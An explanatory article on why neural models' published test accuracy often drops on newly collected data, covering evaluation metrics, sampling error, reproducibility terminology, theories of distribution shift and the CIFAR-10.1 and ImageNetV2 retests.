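# Why the published accuracy of neural models often falls on newly collected data

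## What a published accuracy measures and how a retest can differ

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers fit the weights to examples, a process called training, instead of writing rules by hand. Many networks sort inputs into classes, such as X-rays with and without pneumonia, or photographs of a thousand kinds of object. Researchers judge such a network mainly by its accuracy, the share of examples it labels correctly in a test set. The test set consists of labelled examples that developers keep out of training. Researchers publish the accuracy, others try to beat it, and prospective users take it as a forecast of how well the model will work for them.

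A model's published accuracy is often higher than its accuracy on newly collected data. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They followed the original procedure as closely as they could, but accuracy still fell by roughly 11 to 14 percentage points. Distribution shift, meaning that a different process produced the new data, is the usual explanation for such a fall and sometimes the right one. Several other things also lower a score in the same way, including faults in the original measurement.

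### How researchers train and score a model

Developers first choose an architecture, which sets how many layers of weights the network has and how they connect. The weights start at random values. The training program then runs the network on a batch of labelled examples, uses a formula called the loss to measure how far the outputs are from the correct labels, and adjusts each weight slightly to lower the loss. It repeats these steps many thousands of times. One pass through all the training examples is called an epoch.

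The developers also choose the training settings. These include the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step; the number of epochs; and the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the examples. They may also include data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the examples. Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020), in *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, rotated their chest X-rays by up to 45 degrees and shifted them by up to 15%. Small choices in these settings can matter a good deal, and papers often leave some of them out.

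Developers split their data three ways so that they can choose settings without using the test set. They fit the weights on the training set, compare settings on a validation set, and score the final model on the test set. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes the procedure as "Anything goes on the training set. Rank models on the test set." A benchmark is a public dataset with a scoring rule that people use to compare models this way.

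The split only works if the test set plays no part in any decision about the model. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, would reserve the word "test" for data not used in development, which excludes a set used to decide when to stop training. But Recht and colleagues note that most ImageNet researchers both developed and tested their models on the official validation set.

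Why should a score on some thousands of stored examples tell anyone about cases that do not exist yet? The argument needs a little notation. Let D be the process that produces examples, each an input x with its correct label y, and let f be the trained model. What a user wants to know is

accuracy on D = the probability that f(x) = y for a new example from D.

Nobody can observe all of D, so researchers take a test set S of n examples from it and report

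accuracy on S = (number of examples in S with f(x) = y) / n.

The accuracy of f on S is a fair estimate of its accuracy on D if S is a random sample from D and nobody used S to build or pick f. It is also a fair forecast of the accuracy a user will get if the user's own cases come from D. Recht and colleagues point out that essentially all empirical evaluation in machine learning rests on this assumption.

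A published accuracy can measure the wrong thing without any visible sign in the score. Baygin and colleagues give the example of EEG recordings, which researchers cut into short segments. If segments from one person land in both the training and the test set, the accuracy measures performance on new segments from people the model was trained on, but a clinic needs to know how it performs on new people. Repeating the split a hundred times makes the estimate very stable but does not fix this. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a widely used fake-news corpus, similarly argues that when the benchmark differs from the conditions of use, a bigger model or dataset does not remove the resulting bias, and only different data or a different protocol will.

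### Accuracy, precision, recall, F1 and AUC

Accuracy is a poor summary when one class is rare. The counts below come from a worked example in *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026). In this report, the positive cases stand for patients who have a disease.

| | Model predicts disease | Model predicts no disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease present | 80 true positives | 20 false negatives | 100 |
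| Disease absent | 90 false positives | 810 true negatives | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

The model correctly classifies 80 of the 100 patients with the disease and 810 of the 900 without it, an accuracy of 89%. Labeling every patient healthy would give an accuracy of 90% but miss everyone with the disease.

Precision is the share of positive predictions that are correct, here 80/170, or 47%. Recall is the share of actual positives that the model finds, here 80/100, or 80%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which comes to 0.59. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a model needs both high precision and high recall to get a high F1.

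Most classifiers output a number, and the developers pick a threshold above which it counts as a yes. In another of Baygin and colleagues' examples, the same outputs gave a recall of 0.78 and a precision of 0.70 under one threshold, and a recall of 0.95 and a precision of 0.35 under another. The AUC (area under the curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that the model gives a higher number to a random positive case than to a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Computing it requires the raw outputs, not just the four counts in the table.

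Precision, F1, accuracy and AUC respond differently when a retest has a different mix of positive and negative cases. Baygin and colleagues kept a model's behaviour fixed, at 80% correct on positives and 90% correct on negatives, and reduced the share of positives from one case in two to one in a thousand. Precision fell from 0.889 to 0.008 and F1 from 0.842 to 0.016, while accuracy rose from 0.850 to 0.900. AUC does not change if the distribution of outputs within each class stays the same. A hospital where a disease is rare could therefore report that a model's F1 had fallen sharply even though the model classified sick and healthy patients as well as before.

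### How much a score moves by chance

A test set is a sample, and another sample would have given another score. If the model's true accuracy is p and the n test cases are independent, each case is like the toss of a coin that comes up "correct" with probability p, and the standard error of the measured accuracy is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

For an accuracy of 90% on 1,000 cases, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/1,000), or about 0.0095. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin of about 1.9 percentage points either way. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so halving it takes four times as many. For the 10,000 images of the new ImageNet test set, Recht and colleagues put the margin at one percentage point at most, far too small to account for the drop in accuracy they measured.

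Accuracy measured on a small test set is imprecise. *Beyond Anatomy* (2026), on models that classify autism from brain scans, works through a reported accuracy of 95% on 60 people. That is 57 correct answers, and one more mistake would have lowered the accuracy to 93.3%. The simple formula gives a range of about 89.5% to 100.5%, though accuracy cannot exceed 100%. The Wilson interval, a corrected version that stays between 0 and 100%, gives 86.3% to 98.3%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against using the simple formula with fewer than a few hundred cases.

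A retest has its own sampling error, which combines with that of the published score. With 1,000 cases in each test set and accuracies near 90%, the difference between the two scores is uncertain by about 2.6 points either way. A fall from 90% to 88% is within that margin, so sampling error alone could explain it.

The n in the formula has to count independent cases. If the claim is about new people, 600 EEG segments from 30 people count as 30 cases. The margin also depends on which accuracy is being estimated. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 report from the US standards institute, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the fixed questions of a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second is more uncertain because the benchmark's questions are only a sample of that population. Two language models can therefore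 differ reliably on the benchmark without differing reliably in general, and a reader who expects a result to carry over to new data needs the wider margin.

Even the wider margin describes only one finished model, not how accuracy would vary if somebody trained it again. Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar (2024), in *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?*, cite an experiment in which 16 identical training runs of LeNet5, a small network for reading handwritten digits, ended at accuracies between 8.6% and 99.0%. The low end is about what guessing among ten digits would give, so at least one run had failed, and the range is not a typical spread. Still, if a team publishes the accuracy of its best run, the next run will probably score lower.

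### Same data, new code, new data

People who "check" a published result may be asking any of three questions.

A reproduction is an attempt to get a paper's result again on the paper's own data, usually with the authors' code. Success shows little more than that the procedure produces the reported number. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) warns that an undetected error in the code will produce the same wrong result a second time.

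A reimplementation is a new version of a method, written from its description without the authors' code. It tests the paper as much as the method. Recht and colleagues had to reimplement Fisher vectors, an image-recognition method older than today's neural networks, because they found no public code that reached the published accuracy. Their version came out 17% below the published figure. They called it a baseline inspired by the method, since a missing detail, rather than the method itself, may explain such a gap.

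In a retest, researchers score a model or method on a dataset other than the one in the original paper to see whether the result holds. Medical researchers call this external validation when they test the finished model, unchanged, on data from another institution. A team may instead use the published method to train a new model on its own data, which tests whether the method works elsewhere but reveals little about the original weights. If the team also writes its own code, it has changed the data, the weights and the program at once, and any of them could explain a low score.

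Published sources disagree on what "reproducibility" and "replicability" mean. For the National Academies, reproducibility means consistent results from the same data and code, and replicability means consistent results from studies that each collected their own data. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional body in computing, used the two words the other way round until 2020, according to its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020). The two bodies' definitions still differ slightly. A rewritten program that gives the old result on the old data is a replication under ACM's wording but meets neither of the Academies' definitions, and Desai and colleagues would call it "independent reproducibility". *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (2021) compared definitions from six contexts and found them incompatible. When an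 article reports that a model "failed to replicate", readers therefore need to check whether the team kept the original data, code or trained weights.

### Why one retest cannot explain a drop

Suppose a model with a published accuracy of 95% scores 88% on somebody else's data. There are at least six possible reasons.

- Chance: the new sample may contain more hard cases than usual, or the published sample fewer.
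- Test-set overfitting: developers who pick among many versions by looking at one test set end up with a version that suits those particular examples. In measurements across 2,047 datasets, *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) put the gain from letting held-out scores guide such choices at 0.013 to 0.045 of AUC.
- Data leakage: the model had information in training that new cases do not offer. Liao, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Are We Learning Yet?*, cite the image benchmark CIFAR-100, where 10% of the test images had duplicates in the training set and scores fell by as much as 14% in relative terms once researchers removed them.
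- Distribution shift: the new cases come from a different process, such as another scanner, a later year or another mix of patients.
- Different labelling: the people or programs that labelled the new data may have drawn the line elsewhere. Cohen and colleagues blame this, more than any difference in the images, for the uneven results of chest X-ray models across datasets. For pneumonia, they found that new labels for a set of existing X-rays agreed with the old ones at an F1 of only 10%.
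- A different implementation: the retested program may not be the published one in every detail that matters. Liao and colleagues describe three codebases for one reinforcement-learning algorithm, where the best earned an average reward of nearly 2,000 on a standard task, against 500 for another.

Recht and colleagues wrote part of this down as an identity. Let S be the original test set and D the process behind it, and S′ and D′ their counterparts in the retest. Then, in terms of accuracy,

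S − S′ = (S − D) + (D − D′) + (D′ − S′).

The first bracket is what the original score gained from the developers' use of the test set and from any luck in the original sample. Copies of test images in the training data would also increase it. The second bracket is the effect of the change in process, which includes any change in labelling because a process here produces both inputs and labels. The third is the sampling error of the retest. No bracket covers a different implementation, because the identity assumes that f is the same model throughout.

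The retest supplies only the left-hand side, 7 points in the example. The size of the new test set limits the third bracket, but the score alone is not enough to divide the rest between the first two. All 7 points could come from overfitting to the original test set or from a real change in the data. Recht and colleagues concede that for a single model they see no clear way to separate the two. To learn more, researchers have to hold some causes fixed while others vary. They can score many models on the same new data, collect a second test set by the original procedure, alter one cue in the images at a time, or check the original code for leaks.

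## What theory says about accuracy when the data change

Among the causes that can lower a score on new data, distribution shift has the most developed theory. It is the term D − D′ in the identity of Recht and colleagues, which represents the effect of the change in process. Statisticians and computer scientists have classified such changes, found ways to divide a drop in accuracy among the different kinds, and set upper bounds on its size. They have also proved that some questions cannot be answered without labelled cases from the new source.

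### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

Let X be an input and Y its correct label. P(X) describes how often each input occurs, P(Y) describes how often each label occurs, and P(Y|X) describes how likely each label is for a given input. P(X) and P(Y|X) together determine how often each pair of input and label occurs, so when the distribution of pairs changes, at least one of the two must have changed.

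- Covariate shift: P(X) changes and P(Y|X) does not. ("Covariate" is a statistician's word for an input variable.) A hospital with older patients gets more X-rays that are hard to read, but any given X-ray still warrants the same diagnosis.
- Label shift: P(Y) changes, while the inputs within each class look as they did before. A test from a specialist clinic, where 30% of patients have the disease, goes into general practice, where 5% do.
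- Concept shift: P(Y|X) changes. Two people of the same age, job and schooling have different chances of earning over $50,000 if one lives in California and the other in Puerto Rico. A hospital whose doctors define pneumonia differently also produces a concept shift.

Label shift can do a lot of damage without touching accuracy. Suppose a model has a sensitivity (another name for recall) of 90% and a specificity of 90%, meaning that it clears 90% of the healthy. Among 1,000 patients at the clinic and 1,000 in general practice, it does this:

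| | Clinic, 30% sick | General practice, 5% sick |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients | 300 | 50 |
| True alarms | 270 | 45 |
| False alarms | 70 | 95 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 79% | 32% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |

Accuracy stays put only because the model is equally good on both classes.

The three kinds overlap more than their definitions suggest. The chance that a patient who sets off the alarm is sick falls from 79% at the clinic to 32% in general practice. To somebody who looks only at the model's output and the diagnosis, this is a change in P(Y|X), although the only underlying change is that a smaller share of patients are sick.

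Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, show the same ambiguity in a model that predicts Y as φ times X and is scored by squared error. In one version, Y causes X, and the average of Y moves from μ₁ to μ₂. In the other, X causes Y, and the average of X moves by the same amount. The loss changes by (1 − φ)²(μ₂² − μ₁²) in both versions. The sensible explanation is a shift in Y in the first version and a shift in X in the second, but we can't tell which is right from the change in loss without knowing how the data were generated.

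### Dividing one drop between two causes

Even when the causes of a drop in accuracy are known, there can be more than one way to divide the drop among them. Suppose a model is right on 95% of easy cases and 60% of hard ones. At the original site 90% of cases are easy, so its accuracy is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%. At the new site only half the cases are easy, and the model is right on just 80% of those because the relation between input and label has changed. Its accuracy on hard cases is still 60%, so its overall accuracy is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 60% = 70%. The change in the mix of cases accounts for 14 points of the 21.5-point drop if we calculate its effect using the model's accuracies at the original site, but only 8 points if we use its accuracies at the new site.

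To answer, one needs the two combinations that never occurred, in which only one thing changed:

| | Easy cases 95% correct | Easy cases 80% correct |
|---|---|---|
| 90% easy, 10% hard | 91.5% | 78% |
| 50% easy, 50% hard | 77.5% | 70% |

If the mix changes first, accuracy falls from 91.5% to 77.5%, so the mix accounts for 14 points and the changed relation for the remaining 7.5. If the relation changes first, it accounts for 13.5 points and the mix for 8. The two splits differ by 6 points because a fall in accuracy on easy cases lowers overall accuracy less when there are fewer easy cases. This interaction is the product of the 40-point fall in the share of easy cases and the 15-point fall in accuracy on them.

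The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings, averages each change's contribution over all the orders. This assigns (14 + 8)/2 = 11 points to the mix and (7.5 + 13.5)/2 = 10.5 to the changed relation, which add up to the full drop. The average is a reasonable convention, but it isn't always the number a user needs. A hospital that wants to know how much accuracy it would gain by sending the model the old mix of patients should use 8 points, the difference between 78% with the old mix and the 70% it has now.

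Zhang and colleagues extend this to any number of causes. They write the data-generating process as a chain of mechanisms, change each subset of the mechanisms in turn, and average each mechanism's effect across the subsets. They make the strong assumptions that the causal links are known and that every variable in the system is recorded.

Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*, applied the approach to networks that outline multiple sclerosis lesions in brain scans. They used data from 53 patients at four centres, with lesions marked by seven experts, and measured how well the network's outlines overlapped with the experts'. When they trained on one expert's markings and tested on another's, they attributed 7.4% to the change in marking and 1.6% to the change in images. When they trained on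 three centres and tested on the fourth, they attributed 6.5% to the images and 2.6% to the marking. This is the expected pattern, which is mildly reassuring about the method. But the spread around each average was larger than the average itself (7.4% ± 8.9%, for instance), and they have not yet checked the method on artificial data where the true shares are known.

### Importance weighting

The developers can calculate the 77.5% in the table without any labels from the new site if they know that half the cases there are hard. They score the original test set again, weighting each case by its kind's share of cases at the new site divided by its share in the original test set. Easy cases went from 90% of the total to 50%, so each counts as 50/90, or 0.56 of a case. Hard cases went from 10% to 50%, so each counts as 50/10, or 5 cases. The weighted accuracy is 77.5%.

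This is importance weighting. In general, a case with input x gets the weight

w(x) = p′(x)/p(x),

where p(x) and p′(x) are the densities of x in the old and the new data. Developers can also use the weights in training, so that the model works harder on the kinds of case it will meet later. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) traces the method to a paper by Shimodaira from 2000. Nobody can count "kinds" of photograph, so researchers usually train a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and compute the weights from the probabilities it gives.

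If the shift is purely a covariate shift and the weights are correct, the accuracy forecast is correct on average. In the example, it is 7.5 points too high because the relation between inputs and labels also changed, and weighting corrects only for the change in the mix of inputs.

Weighting also makes the estimate less precise. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size, (sum of the weights)²/(sum of the squared weights). In the example, 1,000 test cases, 900 easy and 100 hard, have an effective sample size of 360, so the weighted estimate is about as noisy as an unweighted one from 360 cases. A few very large weights can reduce the effective sample size much further. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) derives the link between large weights and a small effective sample, and *Minimum Wasserstein distance estimator under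 covariate shift* (2026) lists the resulting instability among the method's well-known faults.

One remedy is to make the weights more equal by raising them to a power between 0 and 1. Taking square roots makes the 1,000 cases count as 800 instead of 360, but the forecast becomes 86%, which corrects for only slightly more than a third of the change in mix. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* points out that the best power depends on the severity of the shift, the noise in the labels and other things that the developers do not know.

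Importance weighting cannot account for new cases that have no counterpart in the old data. If the original test set contained no children, reweighting its adults cannot show how accurate the model is on children. In *MANDOLINE*, Chen (2021) identifies this lack of overlap and inputs with very many dimensions as weaknesses of importance weighting. Images have both problems. The second classifier may find some trace of the scanner that perfectly separates old images from new ones, and the weights then approach zero or infinity even if the trace has nothing to do with the diagnosis. Such irrelevant differences are a reason not to weight, since *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) shows in a worked model that correcting for a shift with no bearing on the label makes the predictions worse.

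Importance weights may stop affecting a neural network as training continues. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) tested weight ratios from 256:1 to 1:256 on several architectures and datasets. The weights had a clear effect early in training, but after enough epochs most of the weighted networks were indistinguishable from unweighted ones. This is probably because a large network eventually fits every training example, leaving little loss for the weights to multiply. L2 regularisation, which penalises large network parameters, restored some of the effect. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reported that the effect also faded in networks that tell cats from dogs.

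### A ceiling on the new error

Importance weighting tries to estimate the new accuracy. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked instead how bad it could get. Their result is for tasks with two classes and concerns error, which is one minus accuracy. Leaving aside the uncertainty from finite samples, it is

new error ≤ old error + ½d + λ.

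- The old error is the share of cases from the original source that the model gets wrong, 8.5% in the example above.
- The divergence d measures how different the inputs are. Take any two models from the class under study, say all networks with one architecture, and compare how often they disagree with each other on old inputs and on new ones. ½d is the largest gap that any pair produces. It requires no labels.
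- The joint error λ belongs to the model in the class that does best on both sources together. It is that model's old error plus its new error.

The proof compares the model, h, with the best joint model, h\*. On new data, h can be wrong only where h\* is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree on new data at most ½d more often than on old data. On old data, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, which happens no more often than the sum of their errors on old data. The error of h on new data is therefore at most its error on old data plus ½d plus λ, where λ is the sum of h\*'s errors on old and new data.

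λ is where concept shift enters. If the same input deserves one label at the old site and another at the new one, no single model can be right at both, and λ is large. Ben-David and colleagues conclude that nobody can then hope to find a good model for the new source by training on the old one. Later bounds differ in how they measure divergence, but *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) finds a term for the divergence between the old and new inputs in essentially all of them.

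The bound is nearly useless as a forecast, mostly because it covers the worst case. In the easy-and-hard example, suppose the class contains two models that disagree on exactly the hard cases. The hard cases went from 10% to 50% of the total, so ½d is at least 40 points. Even with λ at zero, the bound then allows an error of 48.5%, when the actual error is 30%. It would allow the same error if accuracy had risen on the new data. The pair of models that determines d may also be unrelated to the model in use. A richer class is more likely to contain a pair that agrees on every old input and disagrees on every new one, in which case ½d is 1 and the bound rules out no error rate.

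Estimating the bound from a finite sample loosens it further. Ben-David and colleagues applied their theory to Amazon reviews, training simple linear models to separate positive from negative reviews of one type of product and testing them on another. They had between 5,000 and 6,000 unlabelled reviews per product type, and their models had 1,600 inputs. With 5,000 reviews, the full formula's allowance for sampling error alone is about 9.7, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. They acknowledged that they had far too little data for the formula to give meaningful numbers.

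They did find the divergence useful as a rough guide. They trained a classifier to tell the reviews of two product types apart, and the easier this was, the more accuracy a model lost in moving from one type to the other. λ is less useful in practice because estimating it takes labelled data from the new source, and they note that anyone with enough of that data would not need a model trained on another source.

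### Harder cases, changed relations and new cases

With some labelled cases from the new source, one can split the drop in accuracy into parts instead of only bounding it. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) consider a user with enough new labels to score a model but too few to train one. The old and new relations between input and label can be meaningfully compared only for inputs that occur in both datasets. They therefore construct a shared population C, in which an input is common if it is common in both the old and the new data. Its density is proportional to p(x)p′(x)/(p(x) + p′(x)), where p and p′ are the input densities of the old and new data.

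Let a(x) be the model's accuracy on cases with input x at the old source, and a′(x) its accuracy on such cases at the new one. In terms of accuracy, their split is

drop = [average of a over D − average of a over C]
+ [average of a over C − average of a′ over C]
+ [average of a′ over C − average of a′ over D′].

The top line is large when the new source has more of the cases that were already hard at the old source. The middle line measures concept shift, because it holds the inputs fixed and changes only their relation to the label. The bottom line is large when the model does badly on cases that were rare or absent in training.

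In the easy-and-hard example, C is 79% easy. The three lines come to 3.7, 11.9 and 5.9 points, so the mix accounts for 9.6 points and the changed relation for 11.9. The Shapley value gave 11 and 10.5. The two methods use different conventions for dividing the same interaction, and neither is wrong. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that other choices of C are possible and that the division between the top and bottom lines can be somewhat arbitrary. Their conclusions changed little when they tried some other choices of C.

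The split is useful because each part suggests a different repair. Cai and colleagues tested this on US census data, predicting whether a person had a job and building the shifts themselves so that they knew the right answer. In one case they trained a model on West Virginia without data on schooling. It was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland, where people tend to be better educated. Using the method, they attributed much of the drop to a changed relation between the inputs and employment. When they added schooling to the inputs and retrained, still on West Virginia alone, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%, so the relation had changed only because a variable was missing.

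They also trained a model only on people aged 25 or under, most of whom are still in school. It reached 66% accuracy on the general population, and the method attributed the drop to cases that were rare in the training data. Training on people of all ages raised accuracy to 73%. When young people were over-represented in the training data rather than the only group, the method attributed more of the drop to familiar cases that were hard to predict. Reweighting the existing data alone then raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

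Their last case shows that a method meant to remove distribution shift may not improve accuracy. The method, DANN, trains a network so that its internal features look the same for old and new inputs. On satellite images from before 2013 and from 2016 onwards, it reduced the part of the drop due to unfamiliar features. But the relation between those features and the correct label became less stable, and DANN did no better than ordinary training.

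### Which kind dominates

Much of the research on distribution shift has concentrated on covariate shift. For tables of numbers and categories, that looks like the wrong emphasis. Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023), built a collection of real shifts called WhyShift from US census records and from traffic data, and used the method of Cai and colleagues to divide each drop. They looked at 169 pairs of old and new sources where accuracy fell by more than 8 points. In 87.2% of the pairs, a changed relation accounted for more than half of the drop. (Their introduction puts the share at 80%, without explaining the difference.) The examples they single out vary a good deal:

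| Task and change of source | Drop in points | Share due to a changed relation |
|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Moving house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Road accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
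| Income, younger to older people (an artificial shift) | 11.2 | 0% |

Liu and colleagues suspect that missing variables cause concept shift, as in the West Virginia example. A census table does not record the local economy, which affects what people earn. A photograph usually contains everything a person needs to label it, so the researchers expect concept shift to be rarer in images unless the labels are very noisy. Chest X-rays may be an exception, because Cohen and colleagues found that two sets of pneumonia labels agreed poorly.

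*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023; last revised August 2025) expands the study to 8 datasets, 172 pairs and 45 methods. Changed relations are still the most common kind of shift. Methods designed to be robust to distribution shift did no better than ordinary ones, and the choice of basic model and settings mattered more than the technique added for robustness.

These figures deserve some caution because several of the datasets come from the same US census survey, the reference model used to divide the drops was a collection of decision trees, not a neural network, and accuracy had already fallen a lot in all 169 pairs. Most of the changes in the tables are also between places, and the only one listed over time came mainly from the inputs. Still, a team whose model fails on tabular data from another region should probably look for a missing variable before trying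 importance weighting.

The drop may also be concentrated in one part of the population. Liu and colleagues found that, between California and Puerto Rico, the relation changed most for college graduates in business, management and education. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, have since made this search systematic with a method that looks for subgroups with an unacceptable fall in performance and then for the variables that explain it.

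### What only new labels can settle

Even excellent data from the old source cannot always show a developer whether a model will fail on a new one. Li (2026) gives a small example in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, in which a model can use two cues. One is right 77.5% of the time everywhere. The other is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in one dataset but has no stable link to the task, and it is right 90% of the time in the training data. Given enough data, the model learns to rely on the shortcut. At a new source where the shortcut is right 85% of the time, the model is still more accurate than the reliable cue. At another, where the shortcut is right only 35% of the time, the same model does worse than a coin toss. The training data are the same in both cases, so the developer cannot use them to predict which will occur.

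Unlabelled inputs from the new source help less than one might hope. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, describe a pair of tasks that look identical to the developer. In a version with round numbers, the old inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a model is a cutoff that answers "yes" below it and "no" above. The correct answer is "no" between 0.7 and 0.9 and "yes" elsewhere. The best cutoff is 0.7, which is wrong only on the 10% of old inputs above 0.9. The new inputs all lie above 0.9, so the same cutoff is wrong on every one of them.

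If the correct answer for the new cases is still "yes", the old model is wrong on all of them, and importance weighting corrects every error by moving the cutoff to 1. If the correct answer has become "no", the old model is right on every new case, and the same change makes it wrong on all of them. The developer has the same labelled old data and unlabelled new data in both tasks, so cannot tell from the data whether importance weighting will help.

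Assuming covariate shift, which means that equal inputs have equal labels, excludes the second task but does not ensure success on the new data. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues prove that no method is guaranteed to succeed under covariate shift and a small divergence, or under covariate shift and a small λ. They interleave the old and new inputs so that no exact value occurs in both. Covariate shift then holds whatever the new labels are, because there are no equal inputs. Two collections of photographs are similar in that they share few, if any, identical images. A small divergence and a small λ together do guarantee success, but checking λ requires new labels.

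In the cutoff example, one labelled case from the new source would be enough to resolve the uncertainty. Real changes require more labelled cases, but often not very many. By the sampling error formula, 200 randomly chosen cases are enough to measure an accuracy of 70% to within about 6 points either way. No bound in this literature is nearly that precise. Dividing the drop into its causes takes a larger sample, because weighting the cases reduces their effective number.

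## Test sets collected a second time by the original procedure

A retest can avoid distribution shift if the new test set is collected exactly as the old one was. D − D′ is then zero, and a drop larger than sampling error must come from the original measurement, for example from test-set overfitting. Recht and colleagues tried this with the image benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Accuracy fell on both, but later evidence suggests that overfitting contributed little. On ImageNet, most of the drop came from a flaw in how they matched the new images to the old ones.

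### How the two test sets were rebuilt

CIFAR-10 has 60,000 tiny colour images in ten classes, such as airplane, cat and truck, and 10,000 of them form the test set. Its creators took the images from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million pictures found by entering about 75,000 nouns into search engines. They paid students to pick out pictures that showed each class, then checked the students' choices and removed near-duplicates.

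Recht and colleagues built CIFAR-10.1, a new test set for CIFAR-10, from the images left over in Tiny Images. They first traced every CIFAR-10 image to its search word, because a class can contain very different things. The most common search word for airplanes, for example, is "stealth bomber" rather than a term for a civilian plane. One researcher then took the role of the student labeler, followed the original instruction sheet, and chose about 9,000 candidates. Another took the role of the original researchers and removed unclear images. From the rest, they drew 2,000 images with the same mix of search words as the original and no near-duplicates of CIFAR-10 images.

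For ImageNet, the researchers modeled their new test set on the official validation set, which has 50,000 images in 1,000 classes, nearly all from the photo-sharing site Flickr. They searched Flickr for pictures from the year after the original collection ended in July 2012, and extended this to two years for classes that ran short. Pictures from the original period would have been a closer match, but the best ones might already be in ImageNet. They sorted the results by upload date because Flickr's "relevance" ranking might rely on a model trained on ImageNet.

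Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, looked at grids of 48 images and ticked those that showed a given class. At least ten workers judged each image, and the share who ticked it is called its selection frequency. The original team had kept images that enough workers ticked, but had not published the cutoff for each class. Recht and colleagues therefore included some original images in the grids, measured how often their own workers ticked them, and chose new images with the same distribution of selection frequencies. For example, if 40% of the original goldfish images had selection frequencies between 0.6 and 0.8, they would take four of the ten new goldfish images from that range. The resulting set of 10,000 images is called ImageNetV2. For both benchmarks, they ran no models on the new images until the set was complete.

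### Lower scores in nearly the same order

A first report by Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, gave drops of 4 to 10 points on CIFAR-10. The 2019 paper put them at 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. It covered 34 models for CIFAR-10 and 67 for ImageNet, including these:

| Benchmark | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Drop in points |
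|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best network | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG, a widely used network | 93.0% | 84.9% | 8.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Weakest model, an older method | 83.3% | 67.9% | 15.4 |
| ImageNet | Best network | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152, a widely used network | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet, from 2012 | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

The ranking barely changed. No model moved more than four places on CIFAR-10 or five on ImageNet. The new accuracy was also easy to predict from the old one. In percentages, the best-fitting lines were

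CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2.

A model that was 4 points better than another on the old CIFAR-10 test set was therefore about 7 points better on the new one. (Similar lines turn up in comparisons across many other changes of data.)

### Does a slope above 1 rule out overfitting?

In their identity for S − S′, Recht and colleagues call S − D the adaptivity gap and D − D′ the distribution gap. One model's scores can't separate the two, but with many models one can see how the drop changes as accuracy improves. If we subtract the identity for an older model from the identity for a newer one and ignore sampling error, we get

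gain on new set = gain on old set − growth in adaptivity gap − growth in distribution gap.

Both slopes were above 1, whereas years of tuning models to the same test images would have produced slopes below 1. Newer models would have had larger adaptivity gaps, so part of each gain on the old set would have vanished on the new one. If all the progress had come from tuning, the line would have been flat.

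This is good evidence, but it has two weaknesses. First, as Recht and colleagues point out, overfitting that raised every model's score by the same amount would not affect the slope. Second, the distribution gap may shrink as models improve, which could hide a growing adaptivity gap. Some shrinking is inevitable as accuracy approaches 100%, because a model that makes few errors has few borderline cases to get wrong.

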